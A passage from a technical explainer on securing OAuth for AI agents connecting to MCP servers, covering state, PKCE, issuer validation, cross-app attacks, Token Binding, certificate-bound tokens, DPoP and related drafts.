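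Adam Barth, Collin Jackson and John Mitchell described the basic problem in 2008 as login cross-site request forgery. In ordinary cross-site request forgery, a web page makes a visitor's browser send an unwanted request to another site where the visitor is signed in. In the login variant, the request silently signs the visitor in to the attacker's account, and the attacker can later read whatever the visitor saved there.

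An attacker can also use OAuth to connect the wrong account. Birch's owner begins to connect the storage service, approves access to Birch's account and receives a code, but does not use it. The owner then makes the Alder employee's browser send that code to the agent's software, which exchanges it for a token and records Birch's account as the employee's storage.

The contracts end up in Birch's account, as they would with a planted key, but this attack is harder to catch afterwards. The software has stored Birch's token as the session credential, so a later check that the agent is using the credential it was given would pass.

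The `state` parameter prevents this. Before opening the login page, the client generates a random value, ties it to the user's browser session and sends it with the request. The authorization server returns the value unchanged with the code, and the client continues only if it matches the value tied to that session. Birch's code would arrive with a value from a different browser session, or with none, so the client would discard the code.

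PKCE, short for Proof Key for Code Exchange, links the start and end of the login by another route:

1. The client makes up a secret, called the verifier, and calculates a SHA-256 hash of it. A hash is a fixed-length value from which nobody can practically recover the original.
2. It sends only the hash, called the challenge, when it asks for approval.
3. The authorization server stores the challenge with the code that it issues.
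4. The client sends the verifier when it redeems the code. The authorization server hashes it and issues a token only if the result equals the stored challenge.

The code that Birch's owner obtained is tied to a different challenge, so the authorization server rejects it when Alder's client tries to redeem it with its own verifier.

MCP requires PKCE, and a client must stop if the authorization server's published settings do not show support for it. Ordinary clients "should" use `state`, but proxies must use it, with a random, single-use value that expires soon, for example after ten minutes. A proxy may store the value only after the user approves the consent page, since an attacker could otherwise skip that page.

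### When one client connects many services

Both defences do not fully protect a client that deals with several authorization servers when one of them is hostile. The hostile server can try to make the client send it a code that an honest server issued, which is known as a mix-up attack. MCP's July 2026 defence is issuer validation. The client records which authorization server it is about to use. If the response names an issuer, the client must compare that name with the recorded one, character by character, before it sends the code anywhere.

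If the authorization server has announced that it always names itself, the client rejects any response without the name. If the server has made no such announcement, the client proceeds without the name. At present, authorization servers only "should" include the name, although MCP's maintainers expect to make it compulsory. Until then, clients lack this protection wherever the authorization server does not supply it. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, points out that none of these ideas is new to OAuth. They matter more in MCP because one client may connect to many servers, each with a different authorization server.

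The best evidence on how often such confusion occurs comes from outside MCP. *Universal Cross-app Attacks* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, USENIX Security, August 2025) examined integration platforms, which connect a user's accounts at many services so that one program can operate them all. Outside developers can add apps to these platforms, and each app brings its own authorization server, so an attacker can introduce a hostile authorization server just by adding an app.

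The researchers excluded six of 24 well-known platforms because they did not let outside developers add apps. They found 16 of the remaining 18 vulnerable: four of the six workflow tools, all eight virtual assistants and all four smart-home systems. Eleven platforms let an attacker take over a victim's account at another app. The other five had the reverse flaw, in which the attacker's account became attached to the victim's platform, much as in login cross-site request forgery. On nine platforms, the attack needed only one click from the victim.

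To test a platform, the researchers connected two ordinary apps and altered the returning login so that its details pointed to different apps. A secure platform would abort the login. They confirmed the flaws with working attacks, using their own accounts and test apps never published in a marketplace. The count of 16 is therefore reliable for the platforms they tested, but they chose prominent platforms, so it is not an estimate for the whole industry.

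The worst case was in Microsoft Power Automate, a workflow tool, where one click could expose a user's Microsoft 365 or Azure data even if they had never used Power Automate. The flaw received a severity score of 9.6 out of 10. Another affected service, identified in the paper only as a leading LLM platform, did not use `state` when it connected plugins. Its engineers added `state` after the first report, but the cross-app flaw remained until the researchers contacted them again.

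PKCE does not help against these attacks. Three of the platforms supported it, but a hostile app in the middle of the login can make the challenge match. An ordinary `state` check also passes, because the victim's own browser started the login. The attacks work because the platform never confirms that the app that issued the code is the app it is about to send the code to.

The proposed fix gives every app a unique ID. The platform ties this ID to `state` and also includes it in the web address where the authorization server sends the user back. When the user returns, the platform compares the two IDs and stops if they differ. The two secure platforms, Zapier and IFTTT, already did this. The change is easy for a platform that has a separate return address for each app, but a platform that uses a single address for all apps must persuade every app's developer to register a new one.

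By November 2024, the researchers had notified all 16 vendors, and nine had fixed their platforms. Six adopted the full repair. The other three added a consent page, which the researchers regard as a temporary measure because it relies on users to reject a malicious app.

Luo and colleagues argue that integration platforms should not rely on validating the issuer, as MCP does. An official Dropbox app and a custom one, for example, can legitimately share one authorization server, so a platform cannot tell them apart by the issuer's name. The draft by Würtele and colleagues includes the repair with separate IDs, but also accepts issuer validation if the client looks up the authorization server's addresses from its issuer name each time and no longer uses an older type of login that returns tokens directly. MCP clients probably meet those conditions when the authorization server identifies itself.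 Two of the draft's four authors also worked on the USENIX study, so the draft's support for that study's repair is not independent. However, the IETF's OAuth working group has adopted the draft.

### Connections that cross users and tenants

A new kind of intermediary stores OAuth tokens for many companies' agents and hands them out or uses them on request. *Demystifying the (In)Security of OAuth-based Account Linking in Connector Ecosystems* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports flaws between tenants at eight such providers. At one of them, Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, Amazon's service for running agents, all tenants shared one return address, so an attacker could become a tenant, add a hostile connector and receive a code intended for another tenant's connector. Amazon fixed this by giving each connector a unique return address and checking it.

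The draft therefore requires any client that serves several tenants to include the tenant's identifier in the comparison, unless the other identifiers are already unique across all tenants.

The same study found that 40 vendors made a different mistake, which was to let one user start a login and another finish it. An attacker begins to connect an account and sends the link to a victim, who approves it. The attacker's agent can then access the victim's files. PKCE doesn't prevent this, because the victim completes a single, consistent login from beginning to end. The fix is to confirm, before redeeming the code, that the user who returns is the one who started the login. The researchers checked 27 Android apps in detail and found the flaw in 23. Their scanning tool detected 20 of those 23.

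These protections can show that the same person started and finished a login with the same app, but not that the account belongs to that person's employer. An Alder employee signed in to a personal storage account could connect it by accident, and the `state`, PKCE and ID checks would all pass.

A company can avoid this by taking the choice away from employees. An optional extension to Model Context Protocol lets the company's identity provider, the system that manages staff logins, authorize connections to MCP servers. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) says that in its own products, an administrator approves a connector once and employees get access through their existing groups the first time they log in. This leaves no manual login for an attacker to interfere with, but an administrator's mistake would affect everyone in the group.

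## Binding a token to a TLS connection or certificate

None of the checks so far stops a thief who finds Alder's file token in a log, because the token really is Alder's. If the thief sends a copy to the file service at 09:20, it will work until the token expires at 10:00.

Such a token can be more useful to a thief than a password because, as text/plain's *Protecting Auth Tokens* (2023) points out, a service usually issues it after the user has completed every login step, including any confirmation on a phone. Services can demand a new login when a token is used from an unexpected location, but such checks are hard to build and also interrupt an employee who takes a laptop to a café.

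Sender-constrained tokens prevent a thief from using a copied token. The client has a private key that makes signatures and a public key that anyone can use to check them. The authorization server ties the token to the public key, and the file service accepts the token only from a client that proves it has the private key. The client never sends the private key, so a thief who copies the token from the log does not get the key.

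The same protection also protects against a dishonest service that receives a token and tries to use it elsewhere. Restricting the token's audience should stop this too, but Fett, Campbell and colleagues (2023) report in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* that many deployments have found this too cumbersome. They consider binding the token to a key the stronger defence.

### How Token Binding works

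Transport Layer Security (TLS) encrypts connections to web addresses that begin with "https". Each connection opens with a handshake, in which the client and server exchange messages and derive secrets that only they know. Token Binding, which the IETF published as three standards in October 2018, uses those secrets to prove which client is at the other end. RFC 8471 defines the protocol, RFC 8472 lets the client and server negotiate its use during the handshake, and RFC 8473 adds it to web requests.

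As Popov, Nystroem and colleagues (2018) describe it in *The Token Binding Protocol Version 1.0*, the process would work like this for Alder:

1. The client creates a key pair for the storage company's site, if possible inside a security chip that won't release the private key.
2. Client and server each calculate the same 32-byte value from the secrets of their current connection. This is the exported keying material, or EKM.
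3. The client signs the EKM and sends the signature with its public key.
4. The server checks the signature. When it issues a token, it includes the public key's identifier or a hash of it.
5. On a later connection, the client signs a new EKM with the same key and presents the token. The server compares the identifier in the token with the one the client has just proved, and rejects the token if they differ.

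The signature also covers two short fields that describe the binding. With ‖ meaning "joined to", the calculation is:

```
signature = Sign(private key, binding type ‖ key parameters ‖ EKM)
```

A thief who recorded the whole request, signature included, could not reuse it, because the thief's own connection has a different EKM and the old signature would not match it. This protection depends on each connection having its own EKM, but a known attack on TLS 1.2 and earlier could make two connections share one. Popov and colleagues therefore forbid Token Binding on those versions unless both sides also use two TLS extensions that prevent the attack.

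Clients use a different key for each site so that sites cannot compare keys to track a user. *Token Binding over HTTP* (Popov, Nystroem and colleagues, 2018) lets a key used for browser cookies cover at most one registered domain, so one key could serve both `login.storage.example` and `files.storage.example`. If an outside company ran the login server on its own domain, that server would see a different key from the file service. The file service can then ask the client to prove to the login server that it holds both keys, and the login server binds the token to the key the file service will see.

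Token Binding stops a thief from using the token on another machine, but malicious software on the client's own machine can still use it, perhaps without the server noticing. An agent's shell could do much the same if it can use the key. The protocol also does not prevent two cooperating clients from sharing a key or signing for each other. Birch's owner wants Alder's agent to use Birch's account and would supply the key along with the token, so this kind of binding does not protect against a planted credential.

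### Why browsers dropped it

Google Chrome had an earlier feature of this kind, called Channel ID. Chrome's developers added Token Binding as an experimental option in version 50 and, according to a Chromium announcement, planned to turn it on for everyone in version 58, but they never did. On August 1, 2018, two months before the standards came out, *Intent to Remove* (Harper, 2018) announced that Chrome would delete the code. Nick Harper also co-wrote the web standard.

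Harper wrote that the benefit of Token Binding did not justify the work of building and maintaining it or the risk of breaking websites. Clients had attempted it in fewer than 0.01% of secure requests. Brian Campbell of Ping Identity, a login software company, objected that ordinary users had no reason to switch on an experimental option. Harper agreed that the figure was a poor measure of interest, but added that few outside developers had asked for the feature.

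More fundamentally, Harper and the supporters disagreed about which kinds of theft mattered. Supporters often cited malicious software on the user's computer, which Chrome's security model does not try to defend against. Harper thought browsers had better tools against malicious scripts in web pages. A malicious browser extension could still use the bound token through the browser, while honest extensions and debugging tools that copy tokens would stop working. To address theft from a server, Harper preferred to give each service a separate token, which would protect users of every browser.

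Software vendors and large companies asked Google to reconsider. Several said they had been waiting for the standards to become final before adopting them, and one security team threatened to move its company away from Chrome. Some of the objectors sold products that would have used Token Binding, but their complaint about timing was fair because Google judged adoption before the standards were final.

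Harper's argument is also weaker for agents than for browsers. Theft from developers' machines is a central danger for agents, as the Nx attack showed, and thieves could not have used bound tokens elsewhere if the private key could not leave the machine. Chrome's version would not have prevented this because, according to text/plain, it kept the key in an ordinary file beside the cookies, where malware could take both. Keys would have been safer in security chips, but some chips were so slow that pages could take dozens of seconds longer to load.

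Microsoft brought Token Binding back to Edge. It kept the keys in a protected area of Windows 10 and enabled the feature only for sites that a company's administrator had listed. Many web servers still did not support it. It also failed wherever a company used a proxy to decrypt and inspect traffic, and these proxies are most common in the regulated industries that most wanted the protection. The Edge team decided to remove the feature from version 130, and Microsoft now marks the setting obsolete.

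The IETF's working group finished its standards just as support for them was disappearing. According to the minutes of the IETF's November meeting in Bangkok (IETF, 2018), Campbell said that "a major browser decided to drop token binding support". A specification for TLS 1.3, the newest version of TLS, was ready for the group's final review, but the IETF's *Concluded WG Token Binding (tokbind)* lists only the three standards from 2018. In *Closing the TOKBIND WG*, Danyliw (2021) called the "planned work complete", which was true of the documents, but the standards were not widely used.

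A separate IETF draft would have applied Token Binding to OAuth tokens, but it never became a standard. Connect2id, which sells OAuth software, says in *Token binding explained* that the effort stalled when the major browsers rejected the changes it needed. Campbell and John Bradley helped write the draft and also worked on the certificate standard that followed. That standard describes practical use of OAuth Token Binding as "infeasible" until programming tools support it better, a limitation that affects agents as much as browsers.

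Chrome has since returned to the idea in another form, Device Bound Session Credentials, which let a website ask the browser to prove that it has a securely stored private key. Chromium's *Intent to Ship* scheduled the feature for version 145 on desktop.

### Tokens bound to a certificate

A certificate is a file that links a public key to a name. In an ordinary TLS connection, only the server presents one. In mutual TLS, the client presents one too and signs part of the handshake to prove that it holds the matching private key. Web servers and programming tools have supported mutual TLS for years, and *OAuth 2.0 Mutual-TLS Client Authentication and Certificate-Bound Access Tokens* (RFC 8705), by Campbell, Bradley and colleagues, builds on that support.

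When Alder's client requests a token over mutual TLS, the authorization server calculates a SHA-256 hash of the client's certificate, called its thumbprint. It puts the thumbprint in the token's `cnf` claim, short for "confirmation". Alder's token would keep its other claims and gain this one:

```json
"cnf": {
  "x5t#S256": "A4DtL2JmUMhAsvJj5tKyn64SqzmuXbMrJa0n761y5v0"
}
```

The thumbprint here belongs to a sample certificate in the standard. If a token is only a reference to a record, the file service queries the authorization server about it and receives the same claim in the response.

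The client must use the same certificate when it connects to the file service. The service takes the certificate from its TLS software, hashes it and compares the result with the claim. If they differ, it refuses the request with a 401 error.

A thief with Alder's token could connect with a different certificate, but its thumbprint would not match the one in the token. Replacing the thumbprint in the token would invalidate the authorization server's signature. The thief could copy Alder's certificate, which is not secret and which TLS versions before 1.3 send unencrypted, but could not sign the handshake without the private key.

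The file service uses the certificate only to check that the client holds the key, so it does not need to know who issued the certificate, and a client can sign its own. Campbell and colleagues describe this for applications that have no secret registered with the authorization server. Each running copy of the application makes a certificate and receives tokens bound to it. The authorization server should also bind the refresh token to the certificate, since a thief could otherwise use a stolen refresh token to get new access tokens.

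An operator could give each agent session its own certificate and bind the session's tokens to it, so that a token copied from one session would fail in another. If all of Alder's agents shared one certificate, the binding would still block outsiders who lacked its private key, but it would not stop one session from using another's token.

### Issuing and renewing certificates

A replacement certificate has a different thumbprint, even if the name on it stays the same, so every access token bound to the old certificate stops working. The client then has to request a new access token, typically with its refresh token, and repeat the failed request. If the refresh token was also bound to the old certificate, the user may have to log in again. For a short session, an operator can avoid this problem by issuing a certificate that outlasts the session.

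Some companies also use mutual TLS to identify the client to the authorization server. This separate use often relies on a certificate authority, an organisation that checks and signs certificates. The authorization server has to limit which authorities it trusts, or an attacker might get a certificate in Alder's name from a careless authority.

Public certificate authorities are phasing out certificates that identify clients. Let's Encrypt, which issues free certificates, used to let the same certificate identify either a server or a client. Its *Ending TLS Client Authentication* (2025) announced that it would end client use, and the last customers with an extension lost the option after July 8, 2026. Google Trust Services' *Client Authentication Certificates (clientAuth) Deprecation* (2025) set an earlier deadline, saying all requests for client certificates would be rejected from the week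 of April 13, 2026.

Both were responding to Google's rules for the authorities that Chrome trusts. Google's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026) requires certificates that those authorities issue to customers from March 15, 2027 to be for servers only. The policy does not affect a company's private certificate authority, which Let's Encrypt considers a better choice for many of these uses. But because of the policy, a company without a private authority must set one up and run it, or register self-signed certificates with each authorization server.

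Mutual TLS also complicates server configuration. The handshake happens before the client sends its token, so the file service cannot use the token to decide whether to request a certificate. It has to request one from every client or use a separate address for clients that have certificates. Requesting one from every client can confuse browser users, because the browser may prompt them to choose a certificate.

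### Proxies that end the connection

Large services often put a proxy or load balancer in front of their software to accept encrypted connections and distribute requests. The TLS connection ends there, so the proxy receives Alder's certificate but the file service behind it does not. RFC 8705 leaves it to each company to pass the certificate on securely.

The proxy commonly adds the certificate to the request as a header. The file service must then be sure that the header came from the proxy. Otherwise, a thief who could reach the service directly could send Alder's certificate with the stolen token, without proving possession of the key. go-oidc-provider, a software library for building authorization servers, accepts certificate headers only from a list of trusted network addresses, according to its *Sender constraint* documentation.

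If Alder uses a proxy to decrypt and inspect its employees' outgoing traffic, the proxy opens its own connection to the file service. The agent cannot use its key to sign the handshake for that connection, so the file service will reject the token unless the proxy holds the key and certificate the token is bound to.

### Where services use certificates now

Certificate-bound tokens suit programs that a company runs on its own servers, particularly if it already issues certificates to them. A service can satisfy FAPI 2.0, a set of OAuth security rules for banking and other sensitive services, with either certificate-bound tokens or DPoP. The number of services that follow FAPI 2.0 therefore would not show how many use certificates. go-oidc-provider supports both methods, and Google Cloud issues certificate-bound tokens to agents that run on its platform.

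For applications on users' own devices, the library's documentation rules out mutual TLS in browser and phone apps, but the standard by Campbell and colleagues allows any application to use a self-signed certificate. The standard is the better guide for an agent on a developer's computer, because the agent can create a certificate without troubling the user, provided that the authorization server accepts it.

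Fett and colleagues explain that applications running inside a web page need a proof that does not depend on TLS, because browsers handle client certificates poorly and do not support Token Binding. David Waite, one of the DPoP standard's authors, said in the Chrome discussion in 2020 that DPoP was inferior to both older methods but "simply the best that browsers can offer".

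## Binding a token to a key with DPoP

DPoP puts the proof of possession in the request instead of the encrypted connection. For each request, the client signs a short statement with its private key and sends the signed statement in a header beside the token. A proxy that decrypts traffic can pass that header along, so DPoP can work where a certificate-bound token would fail.

### From a new key to an accepted request

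The IETF published DPoP as RFC 9449 in September 2023. Under the rules that Fett and colleagues set out there, Alder's client would go through five steps:

1. The client creates a key pair and keeps the private key.
2. After the employee approves access, the client signs a proof for the authorization server's token address and sends it with the authorization code.
3. The authorization server checks the proof, puts a hash of the public key in the access token, and returns the token with the type "DPoP".
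4. For each file request, the client signs a new proof that also covers the token. It sends the token in the usual Authorization header and the proof in a header named DPoP.
5. The file service checks both and serves the request.

If the type in step 3 is "Bearer", the token lacks this protection, and a client that depends on it must discard the response.

The hash in step 3 is the key's thumbprint, a SHA-256 hash of the public key written in a fixed form. Alder's file token would keep its other claims and gain this one:

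```json
"cnf": {
  "jkt": "0ZcOCORZNYy-DWpqq30jZyJGHTN0d2HglBV3uiguA4I"
}
```

Suppose the client makes a file request at 09:05 UTC on December 1, 2026. Decoded, and with the signature left off, its proof consists of a header and a payload:

```json
{
  "typ": "dpop+jwt",
  "alg": "ES256",
  "jwk": {
    "kty": "EC",
    "crv": "P-256",
    "x": "l8tFrhx-34tV3hRICRDY9zCkDlpBhF42UQUfWVAWBFs",
    "y": "9VE4jf_Ok_o64zbTTlcuNJajHmt6v9TDVrU0CdvGRDA"
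  }
}
{
  "jti": "Q7mZ2c_T9wLxA4eR",
  "htm": "POST",
  "htu": "https://files.storage.example/mcp",
  "iat": 1796115900,
  "ath": "fUHyO2r2Z3DZ53EsNrWBb0xWXoaNy59IiKCAqksmQEo",
  "nonce": "8fK2-vPz.Lq71"
}
```

The public key and the two hashes are sample values from the standard. Each field has its own job:

| Field | What it contains | Why the proof needs it |
|---|---|---|
| `typ` | The label for a DPoP proof | Nobody can pass off a JWT that the client signed for another purpose |
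| `alg` | The signature algorithm | The service can refuse weak ones; the standard forbids unsigned proofs and algorithms based on a shared secret |
| `jwk` | The client's public key | The service uses it to check the signature |
| `jti` | A unique identifier, here 96 random bits | The service can recognise a proof it has already accepted |
| `htm` | The HTTP method | The proof fails with any other method |
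| `htu` | The address, without any query | The proof fails at any other address |
| `iat` | The time of signing | The service can refuse old proofs |
| `ath` | A SHA-256 hash of the access token | The proof fails with any other token |
| `nonce` | A value the service recently sent | The service can tell that the proof is recent; needed only if it issues nonces |

The proof in step 2 has no `ath`, because no access token exists yet.

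The `ath` field matters when one client holds tokens for several accounts. A hosted agent product might use the same key for Alder's token and Birch's. Without `ath`, someone who captured a proof made for Birch's token could attach it to a stolen copy of Alder's token.

### What the service checks

The standard lists twelve checks, which a server may run in any order. The file service confirms that:

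1. the request has no more than one DPoP header;
2. the header contains a single well-formed JWT;
3. the JWT has every required field;
4. `typ` is `dpop+jwt`;
5. `alg` is a public-key signature algorithm that the service accepts;
6. the signature matches the key in `jwk`;
7. `jwk` does not contain a private key;
8. `htm` matches the method of the request;
9. `htu` matches the address of the request, ignoring any query;
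10. `nonce` matches one that the service supplied, if it supplied one;
11. the signing time falls within the accepted window;
12. `ath` equals the hash of the token, and the thumbprint of `jwk` equals the `jkt` value in the token.

A thief with only Alder's token could sign a well-formed proof with a new key. That proof would fail the last check, because the new key has a different thumbprint. If the thief put Alder's public key in `jwk` instead, the signature would fail check 6. The service must also check the token as usual, including its audience and tenant.

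If the token is only a reference to a record, the authorization server supplies the thumbprint, as it does for certificates. The file service still has to compare the keys itself, because it does not send the proof with its query.

A service without DPoP support would probably ignore the thumbprint and accept Alder's token as a bearer token. This lets a company upgrade its services one at a time, but a thief can use the token at any service that does not yet support DPoP. A service that accepts both bearer and DPoP-bound tokens must refuse a DPoP-bound token that arrives as a bearer token.

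### Clocks and nonces

Servers must accept a proof only for a limited time after the client signs it, preferably seconds or minutes. The simplest method is to compare `iat` with the server's clock, but the client's clock may differ from it. *FAPI 2.0 Security Profile* (Fett, Tonge and Heenan, 2025) warns that a difference of a few hundred milliseconds can make a server reject a JWT because its signing time appears to be in the future.

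Their profile requires authorization servers to accept timestamps up to 10 seconds in the future and to reject any more than 60 seconds in the future. Some groups of companies had to allow 30 seconds to eliminate clock errors. The 60-second limit is meant to discourage developers from avoiding these errors by switching off the time check.

A DPoP nonce is an unpredictable value that the server chooses and the client copies into its proofs. If the client omits the nonce or uses an old one, the server refuses the request and returns a current nonce, and the client signs a new proof and tries again. The server can put its own time inside the nonce so that it doesn't have to rely on the client's clock.

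The retry adds a round trip, but a server can avoid most retries by sending the next nonce with a successful response. The client uses that nonce until it receives another. It must store each server's nonce separately, because each server accepts only its own. Once a server has given a client a nonce, the server must reject proofs without one, or an attacker could bypass the protection by omitting the nonce.

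### Remembering used proofs

A time limit still allows someone to copy a proof and use it again within seconds. To prevent this, a service can remember the `jti` of every proof it has accepted and reject duplicates. It has to remember each one for as long as the proof would pass the time check:

```
identifiers to remember = requests per second × seconds a proof stays valid
                        = 1,000 × 60
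                        = 60,000
```

If the service also accepts proofs dated up to 10 seconds ahead, a proof could remain valid for 70 seconds after it arrives, and the list could grow to 70,000 entries. If the nonce lasts five minutes and `iat` has no shorter limit, the list would reach 300,000.

A SHA-256 hash takes 32 bytes, so 60,000 hashes take only 1.92 megabytes, plus database overhead. Storing hashes also stops an attacker from filling the memory with very long identifiers. Accidental duplicates are not a practical concern because, with 96 random bits in each identifier, the chance that any two of 60,000 match is about 2 in 100 billion billion.

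Sharing the list between servers is harder. If four servers run the file service and keep separate lists, a copied proof could work once on each. Fett and colleagues accept that strict single use may not be feasible when servers behind one address share no state. MCP servers are likely to have this problem, and a shared list would bring back some of the coordination that the July 2026 release was meant to remove.

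Nonces do not replace the list, because a client may use one nonce for many requests and a copied proof stays valid as long as its nonce does. A participant made this point in *DPoP & resource leaks*, a discussion in the FAPI working group, and the group then merged a change to the FAPI 2.0 profile.

Because each proof can be used only once, honest clients should sign a new one for every retry. If a connection fails after the service has recorded a proof, resending the same request would look like an attack.

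### Refresh tokens and authorization codes

How DPoP protects a refresh token depends on the kind of client. OAuth distinguishes public clients, which have no credentials of their own at the authorization server, from confidential clients, which do. Applications that people install on their own computers are often public clients.

For a public client that uses DPoP, the authorization server must bind the refresh token to the client's key. The client must use the same key at every renewal, and if it loses the key, the employee has to log in again. The authorization server can bind only the refresh token and issue ordinary bearer access tokens, which protects the longer-lived credential even before the file service supports DPoP.

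A confidential client must already authenticate when it renews a token, so DPoP doesn't also bind its refresh token to a key. The client can therefore change its DPoP key without asking the user to approve access again.

The authorization code is exposed before any token exists. An attacker who finds an unused code in a log, along with the PKCE verifier, could redeem it with a proof signed by the attacker's own key, and the authorization server would issue a token bound to that key. Codes are supposed to work only once, but a large authorization server may run as several copies, and one copy may not yet have a record that another has accepted the code.

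To close this gap, the client can include its key's thumbprint in the original authorization request as the `dpop_jkt` parameter. The authorization server later refuses the code unless the DPoP proof is signed with the same key. The parameter is optional. Like PKCE, it protects against injected codes, but only if the client uses a new key for each login.

The client can send the thumbprint through the employee's browser or directly to the authorization server in a pushed authorization request. The direct route is safer because the client can attach a full proof that it holds the key. FAPI 2.0 requires authorization servers that use DPoP to support this binding, though clients need not use it.

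### What a valid proof leaves open

If all the file service's checks pass, a person or program able to use the token's private key signed a proof for that token, method and address. The proof does not identify the signer, since anyone can create a key and sign with it. Fett and colleagues therefore stress that DPoP is not a way to authenticate a client. As with Token Binding, the proof also does not show that the account is the right one.

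Without a nonce, the service can't verify when the client signed a proof, because the client sets the timestamp itself. Fett and colleagues give the example of a bank employee who creates proofs with future dates on a bank computer, copies them to another machine and uses them later, outside the bank's audit controls. In that case, a proof doesn't show that its sender holds the key.

The `ath` field limits proofs signed in advance to the life of the access token. If a program got brief use of the Alder client's key at 09:05, it could sign proofs dated for any time until 10:00, when the token expires. It might also prepare a proof for renewing the token, but it could not prepare proofs for the new access token, because `ath` must contain that token's hash, which nobody knows yet. The standard therefore advises servers that don't use nonces to issue short-lived access tokens. A server that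 uses nonces can prevent advance signing altogether, because nobody can predict the nonce a later proof will need.

Malicious code that runs beside the client is harder to stop. The standard discusses this mainly for web pages, where an attacker's script may run inside an application that holds a DPoP key. Even if secure storage prevents the script from copying the key, the script can still use it to sign for as long as the client is online. The script may also be able to start a new login and bind the resulting tokens to the attacker's key. Fett and colleagues see no feasible defence within DPoP and tell developers to keep such code out. An agent's shell raises the same difficulty because its purpose is to run code.

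The signature covers the request's method and address, but not its body or other headers. The designers chose this for simplicity, because web software often rewrites requests slightly in transit and a broader signature would break easily. They rely on TLS to protect the rest.

The omission matters more for MCP than for many other services. A conventional file service might use a different address for each folder, so the proof would identify the folder. An MCP client sends all its tool calls to one address with the same method, and puts the tool's name and arguments in the body. The proof for Alder's request would therefore be valid for a call to read a contract or a call to delete one. An attacker would still need the token and a proof that the service had not yet recorded. Certificate-bound tokens do not have this gap on a direct connection, because the client proves possession of its private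 key for the whole encrypted connection.

### What the formal analyses of FAPI 2.0 found

The best evidence on how DPoP holds up inside a complete login system comes from a formal analysis of FAPI 2.0. The OpenID Foundation, the industry body that publishes FAPI, asked researchers at the University of Stuttgart to study the rules while the working group was still writing them. In a formal analysis, researchers describe a protocol, its attackers and its security goals mathematically, then try to prove that the attackers cannot violate those goals, and a failed attempt can reveal an attack.

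*Formal Security Analysis of the OpenID FAPI 2.0 Family of Protocols* (Hosseyni, Küsters and Würtele) adds the DPoP header to a detailed model of browsers, web servers and networks. Attackers in the model can control the network and read messages that leak through logs, but they cannot forge signatures without the key. OpenID Foundation (2025) deliberately assumes attackers this strong, with access even to communication that is normally encrypted.

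The researchers found several attacks on the drafts. The working group amended the rules, and the researchers then proved that the amended version met its goals. According to the OpenID Foundation's *FAPI 2.0*, the first round took place in the summer of 2022. A second round covered signed messages, automatic client registration and logins on a separate device. The OpenID Foundation later announced that this round had also ended in a proof.

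The final profile still warns of two weaknesses that affect DPoP. One is replay with an altered request. An attacker who obtains a proof for a payment might attach it to a request with a different amount or destination account, because the signature does not cover the body. Fett, Tonge and Heenan suggest four possible remedies:

- short-lived nonces;
- a list of used identifiers;
- signatures over the whole request, using a companion standard called FAPI Message Signing;
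- certificate-bound tokens in place of DPoP.

The profile requires none of these remedies, because each has drawbacks and many companies do not face such a powerful attacker. A list of used proofs stops an attacker who reuses a proof after the original request has arrived. However, an attacker who intercepts the original request could change its body and deliver it first, and only a signature over the body would expose the change.

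The other weakness is the "Cuckoo's Token Attack", which lets an attacker use a stolen token without getting the key. *An Extensive Formal Security Analysis of the OpenID Financial-grade API* (Fett, Hosseyni and Küsters, 2019) described it for the previous version of FAPI.

Suppose a hosted agent product serves both Alder and Birch and signs DPoP proofs for both with one key. The owner of Birch has a copy of Alder's token and controls an authorization server that the product trusts to issue tokens for the file service. That server gives Alder's token to the product as if it were a new token for Birch. The product signs a valid proof, and the file service sends Alder's files to Birch's session.

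Certificate-bound tokens have the same weakness. The client can prevent the attack by using a different key with each authorization server, because the stolen token would then contain the thumbprint of another key. Fett, Tonge and Heenan think that few systems meet the conditions for the attack. In MCP, where each service specifies its own authorization server, the attacker would first have to make the client accept a hostile one for the file service, but separate keys are still an easy precaution.

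The proofs have limits when applied to agents. Hosseyni and colleagues wrote them by hand, so they are laborious to verify and need rechecking whenever the rules change. FAPI 2.0 also excludes public clients, because its working group knows of no way to make them equally secure, so the proofs don't cover an agent on a developer's laptop unless it has its own registered credentials.

One of the proved goals is close to the wrong-tenant problem: an attacker should not be able to force an honest user to use the attacker's resources. But this goal covers tokens that the client obtains through the login process, not a key that an agent reads in a document. Even for logins, according to the final profile, an attacker who can read an authorization request may still be able to connect their own account in place of the user's. The profile's 60-second limit on authorization codes leaves little time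 for this attack but does not rule it out.

### Drafts for other protocols

The `htm` and `htu` fields apply only to HTTP. Ordinary DPoP suits remote MCP servers, which use HTTP. A local MCP server instead exchanges messages directly with a client on the same machine, without HTTP, and other messaging systems don't use HTTP either. Two proposals to the IETF would replace the HTTP fields with general ones.

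*Application-Agnostic Demonstration Proof of Possession (DPoP) Framework* (Nandakumar and Jennings, 2025) keeps the way a client obtains a token and changes only the proof the client sends to a service. It replaces `htm` and `htu` with an object called `actx`, which contains the protocol's name and whatever fields that protocol needs to identify one operation. The draft defines those fields only for Media over QUIC, a protocol for live media, so someone would have to write a set for MCP. This version of the draft expired on March 20, 2026.

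*JSON Web Token (JWT) Profile for OAuth 2.0 Enveloped Proof of Possession* (Ambekar, 2026) makes a larger change by having the client put the access token inside the signed proof and send the two as one object, called an EPOP token. A field named `rctx` identifies the destination and the action, and the draft includes an example for an MCP tool call.

Ambekar, who works at eBay, objects that DPoP needs two headers to get through every proxy and gateway between client and service. Many proxies and gateways remove headers they do not recognise, and Ambekar warns that the protection then disappears silently. That can happen if the service falls back to treating the token as a bearer token. But a service that follows RFC 9449 would refuse the request, so the more likely result is an outage, which doesn't help someone who has stolen the token.

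The combined object is 4–9% smaller than a separate token and DPoP proof if the access token is a reference, and roughly 5–14% larger if the access token is a JWT. The draft also lets a client replace its key during a renewal. The old key signs the thumbprint of the new one, and the new key signs the whole message. A public client could then change keys without a new login, which DPoP does not support.

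The draft's substitute for server nonces is less convincing. The client calculates a value called `cnonce` from its public key, the proof's identifier, the current time and an optional seed that the server publishes. In simplified form:

```
T      = floor(current time ÷ step length)
K      = HKDF-SHA256(seed ‖ public key)
cnonce = HMAC-SHA256(K, jti ‖ T)
```

With a step of 30 seconds, the server accepts the current step and the ones just before and after it. This avoids the extra round trip, but none of the inputs is secret. Someone who controls the client can choose a future time and calculate the right `cnonce` for it, as the bank employee could with `iat`. The draft recommends changing the seed periodically, which would invalidate values made in advance, but between changes `cnonce` adds little protection beyond the signed time. Ambekar also describes the checking as stateless, although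 the draft requires every server to keep a list of used identifiers.

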